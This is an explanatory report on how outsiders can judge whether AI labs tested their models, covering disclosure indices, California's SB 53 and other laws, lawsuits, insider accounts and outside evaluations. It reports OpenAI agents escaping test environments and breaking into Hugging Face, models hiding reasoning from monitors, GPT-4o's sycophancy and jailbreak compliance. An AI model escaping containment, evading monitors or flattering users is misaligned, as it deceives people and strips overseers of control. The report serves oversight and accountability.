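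An outside firm, PacketLabs, tested the security of HubSpot's Breeze by trying to break into it, but HubSpot didn't publish the method or the findings.

### What each can support

| | What the researchers examine | How they treat missing information | What a gap shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's ratings | The company's safety framework | 0% on that criterion, or no rating if there is no framework | The company hasn't committed to the practice in its framework |
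| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Public information on the company's main model, including reports it sends in | No point | The company hasn't disclosed enough to earn the point |
| AI Agent Index | Public information on one product, plus emails from its developer | "None found", separate from "None" | The researchers found nothing public about that product |

Any of these gaps could mean that a lab didn't test, or that it tested and didn't publish the results. SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases has the same limit. The scores can still help in interpreting a particular missing report, because they indicate how much a company usually discloses. Missing safety results would be more informative from IBM, which scored 95 points in the 2025 transparency index, than from Midjourney, which scored 14. The few indicators about risk are a better guide here than the total score, as xAI's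 14 points suggest.

Headlines often omit these distinctions. Semafor reported SaferAI's July 2025 ratings under the headline *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and the article begins by saying that AI companies are "nowhere near having strong risk management practices". Further down, it correctly explains that SaferAI reviewed documents and that 0% means a framework doesn't mention a principle. A reader who saw only the headline would think that SaferAI had examined what the companies do. SaferAI's ratings can't establish that the companies' practices are poor, though they may well be. Google DeepMind objected that the ratings didn't take into account all of its safety efforts. This is true of SaferAI's method, but it doesn't show how good those efforts are.

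Semafor also reported that SaferAI had run "the same analysis" in October 2024, when DeepMind's score was twice Meta's, and that Meta had since overtaken DeepMind. Between the two analyses, however, SaferAI stopped counting model cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues say Meta outranks DeepMind in their latest ratings because those ratings count only commitments in frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that considers a wider range of evidence, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta's rise may therefore be due as much to the change in method as to anything Meta did.

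SaferAI's own wording encouraged the confusion. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes SaferAI's website as saying that it rates companies' "risk management practices". *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, a post about SaferAI's earlier ratings, says they assessed how well developers had implemented risk management. The current scale still defines 100% partly as exemplary "implementation", which a written policy can't demonstrate.

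Cambridge's headline about the AI Agent Index, by contrast, correctly says that most of the agents lack safety *disclosures*. But the text below it describes developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices, which assumes that they have such evidence. In the paper itself, Staufer and colleagues write at one point that "most agents lack safety evaluations", which assumes that nobody ran any. The index's entry on safety evaluations for most of the agents was "None found", which fits either assumption.

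## What changes when the law requires a safety report?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety report by the time they release a frontier model. If a company covered by this law publishes nothing, outsiders have more reason than before to suspect that it skipped testing, because a company that had test results would be breaking the law by withholding its report. But companies still choose most of their own tests, and some assessments go only to state officials.

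### Who must test, publish and report

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not list required tests. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, and manages the risks of using a model internally. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an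 unsupervised model, or a model evading control.

If a company writes that it will test every new model for help with biological weapons, skipping the test breaks the law, but if it writes only that it may test, skipping the test probably doesn't. An edit like xAI's change from "would" to "may" in its framework now has legal consequences. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than an earlier bill the governor vetoed. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted California's rules to go beyond reporting.

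The duty to publish is firmer. Before or at release, a large developer must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card is enough if it contains this information. The company may remove trade secrets or details that would endanger the public. If it does, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

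Other information goes only to the government. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A company may therefore have studied whether a model could escape its control and reported this to the state without publishing anything about it. The law requires no public report on a model that only the company's own staff use.

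New York has a similar law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows much of SB 53 word for word but gives companies less time to report incidents and sets higher fines for repeat violations. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services add reporting and publication requirements. The office could, for example, make companies publish the dates of their tests, which were missing from the Grok 4 card.

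The European Union's AI Act directly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice. Under the code, they send a detailed Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

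| | California | New York (from 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | Only what the company's own framework requires | Only what the company's own framework requires | Direct duty to evaluate the model |
| Duty to publish | Risk summaries and results, by release | Risk summaries and results, by release | Summaries where necessary, under the code |
| Confidential reports | Risks from internal use, normally every three months | Risks from internal use, normally every three months | Model Report to the AI Office, under the code |
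| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company might give European officials a full account of its testing but publish only a card with little detail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is the public summary of a fuller document that OpenAI keeps for EU purposes.

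California's fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum fine for one violation is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. A lawsuit that forces a company to hand over internal records is probably a bigger threat than the fine.

### What silence means under a duty to publish

In the earlier invented example, publishing was voluntary. The lab released no report for 160 of its 800 tested models and 190 of its 200 untested ones, so if a model had no report, there was a 46% chance that the lab had tested it.

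Suppose the law now requires a report. The lab might fail to publish one for only 2% of its tested models, or 16 releases. For an untested model, it has to admit that it has no results, lie, or publish nothing. If it publishes nothing half the time, that adds 100 releases without a report. If a model has no report, the chance that the lab tested it is then 16 out of 116, or about 14%.

The same law makes the mere existence of a report less reassuring. When publishing was voluntary, the lab released 650 reports, 10 of them (1.5%) for untested models. Under the law it releases 884, 100 of them (11%) for untested models. A report on an untested model might give the release date, languages and intended uses, all of which SB 53 requires, but very little about risk, so readers have to check what it contains. These numbers leave out any effect the law has on testing, which may be its main benefit.

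SB 53 makes several innocent explanations for a missing safety report much weaker. A company can't say that it was too busy to write up its tests, because the report is due by release. If it fears helping rivals or publishing something dangerous, it can remove details but can't withhold the whole report.

The law also creates some new innocent explanations for a missing report. The model may be too small for the law to cover, and outsiders often can't check this because companies are especially secretive about computing power. Or it may not differ enough from an earlier model. SB 53 requires a report on a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, and each company explains in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial. OpenAI could argue that GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out in March 2026 without its own card, was neither new nor substantially modified.

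A late report can now break the law by itself. If Grok 4.5's training passed the threshold and SpaceXAI hadn't posted the required summaries before it published the model's card, the company missed the legal deadline by six days. That would be true even if it had finished every test before launch.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a company manages that risk, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. A company that falsely claims to have finished a particular biology test before launch now risks a penalty, so such a claim is better evidence than it was in 2025. The law does much less to make vague assurances credible, because it is hard to prove that a company did not test "extensively".

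The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This protects a company that misunderstands what a good evaluation requires, if the mistake was reasonable. Among the Chinese medical researchers who described their trials as randomized, misunderstanding was far more common than lying. If AI companies are similar, the ban will leave many inaccurate claims in place.

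### The missing risk tiers at OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that calls itself an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The accusation covers the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, and identifies it in the document as the framework that SB 53 requires. The framework describes four areas of risk and uses tiers from 1 to 3 to rate how dangerous a model could be. The system cards for the three releases don't include any tiers. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that companies are free to choose their rules, but that "you have to follow through with it".

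OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" that it complied. It had published results for GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. When OpenAI announced the new framework in May, it similarly described it as a way to apply relevant parts of the older one to specific legal duties.

OpenAI's promise is vaguer than the accusation suggests. In the framework, the company says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports at launch. It never expressly promises to publish the tiers. It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and influence operations.

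The Midas Project has a better argument in SB 53, which requires a summary of the results of each catastrophic risk assessment under the framework. If OpenAI assigned Astra a tier, that tier looks like one of those results. But the law doesn't say how detailed a summary must be, and OpenAI could argue that reporting its test results is enough.

How much the gap matters depends on the risk. For Astra, the framework and the card compare as follows:

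| Risk | Tiers in the framework | What Astra's card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | Test results and a "Critical" rating |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Biology test results, but no tier |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No section under that heading |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Tests of alignment and monitoring, but no overall rating |

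Astra's cybersecurity tier is missing, but readers can work out that it is Tier 3 by comparing two OpenAI documents. OpenAI's description of Tier 3 is almost the same as its definition of Critical in the Preparedness Framework.

The Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI's new framework puts a model in Tier 2 for this risk if it is about as good as an expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and hides its behavior so well that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control.

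OpenAI did run tests that bear on this. In Astra's card, OpenAI reports on a honeypot evaluation, which gives a model a tempting chance to misbehave, and on whether Astra could tell it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute also examined how well people could monitor Astra's reasoning. On September 9, five days before Forlini's article, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations. It wrote that a lack of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting, and clarified which evaluations it had built after training.

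So the missing tier is poor evidence that OpenAI skipped loss-of-control testing. The public lacks OpenAI's conclusion from those tests, and outsiders can't easily infer it because the framework gives no score at which a model moves from one tier to the next. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when working as an agent. That comparison doesn't help outsiders work out Astra's tier, because OpenAI hadn't published one for GPT-5.6 either.

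OpenAI may have assigned a loss-of-control tier and recorded it in a Model Report that the public hasn't seen. According to the framework, the company documents its assessments in such a report, which is what California calls a transparency report. But SB 53 requires companies to post transparency reports on their websites, so a confidential filing in Europe or with the Office of Emergency Services wouldn't satisfy the law's requirement.

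Or OpenAI may have run the tests and never used the results to assign a tier. This seems somewhat more likely, since the company calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and continued to organize its cards around the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI would still need to explain why, because it writes in the new framework that it currently estimates how likely and how severe loss-of-control risks are. It could answer most of the complaint with a sentence giving Astra's tier, or saying that it hadn't assigned one and why.

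The ban on false statements covers OpenAI's claim that it is confident in its compliance, but this adds little to the claim's value as evidence, because the company could sincerely believe it complies and be wrong about the law.

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that this dispute was about safeguards. OpenAI said its framework required extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the model's safety report. This case, like xAI's limit on dishonesty, shows that a company should clarify a rule before a release that depends on it.

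### What California has done so far

California does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 over the missing tiers. The state sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

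California may have had a practical reason for its choice of laws, since SB 53 provides for fines and the state also wants a court to order changes at OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, plus any profits from the alleged violations.

California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it contained and monitored its experimental models. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that every major AI lab had identified the same problem and that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

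The complaint says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both figures are right, OpenAI had not told the public about about two-thirds of the incidents, so in this case a lack of disclosure did not mean that the company had not run tests.

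SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of these incidents. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks out of a test environment without hurting anyone could fall outside all of these categories.

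The attorney general's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, and complains that the company answered mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages about selected incidents. The state says it has the number of incidents but few of the details.

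## What can be learned about a lab's testing without its cooperation?

Most outsiders can't demand records from an AI company, as a state attorney general can, but they can test the released model, listen to current and former staff, and read court documents and financial filings. Staff are usually the best source on whether and when a lab tested a model. Testing the released model is better for finding what the lab missed, though it can't show what the lab knew.

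### Testing the released model

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could test GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, without the company's help because Z.ai had released the weights on June 16, 2026. CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8, 22 days after the release. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), published the results on July 17.

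CAISI tested the model's hacking ability, its safeguards and its resistance to hijacking through hidden instructions. Z.ai had reported how well the model writes code, but nothing on these three areas.

| What CAISI tested | How | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | ExploitBench, with 41 known flaws | 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview |
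| Refusal of openly malicious hacking requests | 30 requests, with and without publicly known jailbreaks | Refused most of them |
| Refusal to build attacks as an agent | 10 ExploitBench tasks with no stated malicious purpose | Never refused |
| Refusal of sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions | Answered more often than the US models tested, but less often than the other Chinese ones |
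| Resistance to hijacking | 31 publicly known attacks, then new ones generated automatically | No known attack worked, and it resisted new ones better than other open-weight models |

CAISI put GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The security company Irregular also ran the model itself and, in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, reported strong technical skills, such as writing custom exploits. So the public now has a good idea of how dangerous the model is as a hacking tool, whether or not Z.ai ever measured this.

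It is harder to infer from these results what testing Z.ai did itself. The model's refusals suggest that somebody at Z.ai worked on safety, and developers who train a model to refuse usually run at least a few tests to see if the training worked. But a model can also learn to refuse by training on another model's answers. The results also don't show whether any testing came before launch, because the model would behave the same way if Z.ai had tested it only afterwards or not at all.

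The exploit tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused are just as ambiguous. Z.ai may not have checked for this, may have checked too narrowly, or may have decided to allow such tasks because people who defend computer systems build exploits too. OpenAI, for example, knew from its own tests that GPT-6 Astra didn't refuse every hacking request that used a jailbreak. An outsider who gets the model to comply with such a request has therefore found a kind of failure that OpenAI had already measured and accepted.

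A model's weak safeguards are little evidence that the lab didn't test it. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 40% of the models that labs tested seriously have weak safeguards, compared with 80% of the models they didn't. An outsider who thought there was an 80% chance that a lab had tested its model seriously would lower that to 67% after finding weak safeguards.

Outside testers can also check the results a developer publishes. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI ran its own software test and found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6, but it reproduced Z.ai's reported scores on two other tests, one in science and one in mathematics. If Z.ai had published hacking results, CAISI could have checked those too.

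A low score from an outside tester may mean that the tester failed to bring out the model's full ability. On mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5-10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also warned that it might have got different results, especially for safeguards, if it had tested Z.ai's own online service. The downloaded model is at least as easy to misuse as CAISI's results suggest, because CAISI tried only prompts and people can also remove the model's refusals altogether.

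Outsiders have more trouble testing models that companies keep on their own servers. They normally have to test the finished product with all its filters, and the company can change it at any time, as xAI did with Grok 4's system prompt. CAISI tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with some safeguards switched off, which the public can't do.

Sometimes a visible fault leads a company to explain what it had tested. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users noticed the change, and OpenAI published a detailed review. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had discussed the risk for some time, but had no specific evaluation for it before deployment and had not told its hands-on testers to look for it. Users' complaints showed that the update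 was sycophantic, but they couldn't have established these gaps in testing, because OpenAI could have tested for the problem and decided it was minor.

### What insiders said about OpenAI's testing times

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported (in an article republished by the Sun Journal) that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of the original GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. The Post's three sources, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, said that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

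A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, though he agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. The team had rehearsed for weeks and had human evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners".

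Both sides therefore agreed that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o before release and that the main tests had taken a week. These are the most reliable parts of the story, because the critics had no reason to invent tests and OpenAI had no reason to say falsely that it had rushed them. They disagreed about whether the tests were good enough, and the article doesn't describe the tests in enough detail to settle that. The fallback plan makes the party invitation less damning, since OpenAI was going to launch some version of the model either way, but it doesn't show that a week was long enough to find a subtle problem.

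OpenAI also told the Post that it had committed to allowing more time in future. But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Investing.com's summary of that report, says it drew on eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares this with the six months testers had for GPT-4 in 2023, and quotes a current tester who called the change reckless.

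OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the company was striking a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI defended the shorter testing times without denying them, so testing time probably did shrink, but it is much less certain that the tests became worse in proportion. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, and the six months for GPT-4 may have included fixing problems as well as finding them. Automation helps less with slow work, such as trials with human volunteers or experts probing a model for unforeseen weaknesses.

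The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI ran some safety tests on versions of a model earlier than the one it released. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reports that a former member of OpenAI's technical staff criticized this practice. Insiders' accounts are useful partly because they can reveal such practices, which outsiders would struggle to discover from the released model.

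Insider accounts can also mislead. Employees who think the testing went well have little reason to call a journalist, so the press hears mostly from unhappy ones. An employee on one team may not know what another team tested. Eight sources provide less than eight times the evidence of one if they all heard about the schedule in the same meeting. Insiders who defend a company have their own bias, as with the adviser who denied that xAI had skipped dangerous capability evaluations of Grok 4. Specific statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve the most weight, such as the preparedness team member's admission that the timing was squeezed.

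Former staff can also help explain why a lab doesn't publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on the risks of highly advanced AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. If Kokotajlo was right, OpenAI's silence on a risk became weaker evidence that nobody there had studied it. He was talking about research in general, though, and did not say that OpenAI had withheld test results for a particular model.

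### The three dismissals at OpenAI

The value of insiders' accounts depends on how safe people feel giving them. In 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers with ties to its safety team for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. It was not clear what they had allegedly leaked. That June, several current and former employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn regulators and the public about risks despite confidentiality agreements.

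A larger dispute began on October 1, 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On October 9 it said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not disclosed what each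 of them did.

The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts online:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the company was still writing its rules for the investigation as it went along, and that he tried to follow them.
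- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that he told his managers what he was doing and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its short-term interests.
- Wang said the reason she got was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

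They also denied having leaked information about Astra to the press. OpenAI has given so little detail that the public can't tell which account is closer to the truth. Both could be partly right, since Korbak may have broken a rule about information while doing what he thought was his job. OpenAI may have a good reason not to discuss former employees' conduct in public.

For anyone trying to learn about OpenAI's testing, the dismissals' effect on the remaining staff matters more than who was right. Korbak et al. wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and didn't know where the limits were, and they asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. Even if the dismissals were justified, an employee who doesn't know what the three did can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake. A lack of complaints from OpenAI's staff about its next model will therefore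 be weaker evidence that its testing went well.

Some OpenAI employees still speak up. The three mention a petition on slowing AI development that 394 of them signed. But signing a general statement is less risky for employees than telling someone that a particular test was late or badly done. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage critical safety incidents. AI developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover telling a journalist.

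The letter also contains some evidence of unpublicized safety work. Korbak had helped find out why the reasoning of models like Astra was harder for people to monitor than that of earlier models, so OpenAI had evidently noticed the problem and studied it. The three also called the company's work with outside auditors that summer one of their proudest achievements. They had little reason to flatter a company that had just fired them, though they were also praising their own work.

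### Lawsuits

In a lawsuit, the other side can demand a company's internal records and question its staff under oath. Outsiders might then see dated test plans, raw results and emails about whether to delay a launch. They could compare what the lab planned with what it did, as researchers did with the protocols of the American cancer trials.

California's suit against OpenAI has not yet made such records public. In the complaint, the California Attorney General makes the state's allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that the state thinks they are true but hasn't proved them. The state alleges, for example, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing even when it had evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain its models. A court can check this if the state obtains those policies and the test records. For now, the allegation deserves less weight than OpenAI's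 own admission to the state about how often it had lost control of its agents.

Lawyers write complaints to win, and they can make ordinary testing look bad. California accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing safeguards from its experimental models, but a lab has to do this to measure what a model can do, and Anthropic and xAI do it too. The state's stronger argument is that a model without safeguards needs a secure test environment and close monitoring. California alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped.

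California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to share information.

Even a successful lawsuit may not show what a company tested before release. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the attack that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that it never intended to release. The records might therefore reveal a lot about how OpenAI contains and monitors its experiments, but little about what it tests before launching a product. At least eight other states have sued OpenAI over harm to people who use ChatGPT, according to Boone. Those cases could bring out records of how the company tested the chatbot's effects on vulnerable users, but probably not records of testing related to biological weapons. Such cases can also take years, and the parties may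 settle before any records become public.

### Financial filings and release dates

Publicly traded companies have to describe their business and its risks in filings, and can face penalties for misleading investors. A filing that says a lab completed a particular safety test before launch would therefore be better evidence than the same claim in a blog post. But companies usually describe risks in general terms in these filings, and a warning that testing may miss some problems doesn't show how carefully the lab tested.

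Financial records can be more useful for working out whether a law requires a report. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and CAISI gives its 2025 revenue as $105 million. That is too little for most of the duties in California's SB 53 to apply, so the lack of hacking results for GLM-5.2 doesn't suggest that Z.ai was hiding a breach of that law.

The time between finishing a model and releasing it limits how much a lab could have tested the final version. A lab that finished a model on Monday and released it on Friday can't have run a month-long trial of that version with human volunteers. It may have run one on an earlier version, though, so a short gap doesn't prove that testing was poor. A company may also delay a release while it waits for computing capacity or a better launch date, so a long gap isn't proof of good testing.

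Outsiders seldom know when a lab finished a model unless the lab or an insider tells them. Z.ai did so when it announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on August 14, 2026. It warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A company gives up some publicity and early users by delaying a release, so the delay makes Z.ai's claim a little more believable than a bare assurance. It also means that Z.ai had not finished testing its safeguards when it announced the model. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 within 22 days of release, so a lab could do useful work in two weeks, particularly on a model it already knew well.

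The table ranks these sources from most to least informative about a lab's pre-release testing.

| Source | Whether the lab tested | When it tested | How well it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal records from a lawsuit | Strong evidence | Strong, if the records have dates | Strong, if they include methods and results |
| A company's admissions about its own testing | Strong | Often strong | Good on the faults it admits, weak on the rest |
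| Detailed accounts from several insiders | Fairly strong | Fairly strong | Moderate, since few insiders see all the tests |
| Outsiders' tests of the released model | Weak | Almost none | Moderate, since they find problems that the lab missed or accepted |
| One insider's vague claim | Weak to moderate | Weak | Almost none |
| Time between finished model and release | Weak | Limits the possible dates for tests of the final version | Weak, but can rule out long studies of that version |
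| Unproven allegations in a lawsuit | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| General risk warnings in financial filings | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

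## What can outside evaluators and auditors confirm when a lab gives them access?

A lab that wants outsiders to believe it tested a model can let some of them use the model before release, read the lab's unpublished test results or work in its offices. How much they can confirm depends on the kind of access.

| Form of access | Did the lab run tests? | When? | On which version? | Did results reach the people deciding on release? |
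|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing through an interface before release | Confirms only the evaluator's own tests | Yes, for those tests | Only if the lab labels the version correctly | No, unless the lab tells the evaluator |
| Review of unpublished evidence | Probably, if it includes raw results | If the records have dates | If the records name the version | Only if the lab shares the relevant messages or minutes |
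| Evaluators inside the company | Yes | Yes, from logs | Yes, if they can inspect the model's files | Usually, from staff and internal messages |
| Full audit | Yes, including whether the lab skipped tests it had planned | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the audit covers release decisions |

The last two rows describe what such access could confirm. Evaluators working inside labs have so far mostly studied other things, such as how a lab monitors its own AI agents.

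### Testing through an interface

METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release and published a short summary on June 9. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model without seeing how it works inside. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, so the tasks were too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities.

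METR also drew on its knowledge of earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would take more time, tests and information from the developer.

This is good evidence that somebody outside Anthropic tested the model before release, but it doesn't establish which tests Anthropic ran itself. METR's summary omits the test dates and the exact version tested, which matter because a lab may keep training a model after evaluators have seen it. METR could partly check for later changes by repeating a few tasks on the released model, since very different scores would suggest that the lab had changed it.

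Evaluators often get little time, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra. A short test window does little to weaken a claim that testing took place, since an afternoon is enough to run a test, but it weakens a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability much more, because that claim depends on thorough attempts to elicit the ability.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

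Evaluators can also read a lab's unpublished documents. Anthropic's second risk report, from August 2026, covers February to July and runs to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals. One part deals with misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also thinks they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. For most other kinds of misalignment, it expects its safeguards to prevent a catastrophe. It rates the overall risk as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

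In the public version, Anthropic disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic Risk Report*, another commentary, lists further admissions, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Because Anthropic was willing to publish all this, a reader might reasonably have concluded that it had left out nothing important.

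*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of Anthropic's argument that this risk was low. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. Since capabilities keep improving, their agreement offers little reassurance about later models.

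Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So somebody who read all 186 public pages carefully would still have come away with too favorable a view of the monitoring. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and examples of weak monitoring could well help an attacker. But if the most sensitive examples are also the least flattering, even honest redactions will make a lab look better than it is.

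A review like this also relies on the company's own account of its pre-release tests, so the reviewers would have trouble noticing a test that the company had described wrongly or left out. Raw results with dates would be better evidence.

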